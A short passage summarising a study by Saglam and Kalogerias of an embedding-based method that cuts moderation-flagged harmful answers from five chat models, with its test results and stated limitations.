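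Saglam and Kalogerias tested five chat models with 1 to 20 billion parameters on 2,400 harmful prompts. The method removed nearly all the answers the moderation service had flagged, usually within two steps. On 210 harmless prompts written to look suspicious, it left already safe answers largely unchanged.

The same moderation service supplied the training signal and the test, so the results may partly reflect what the service misses. The answers were only 128 tokens long, and every step requires the model to generate several of them. The method needs only the prompt's embeddings and the resulting answers, so it could in principle work on a model whose weights have just changed, but Saglam and Kalogerias tested it only on models with fixed weights.
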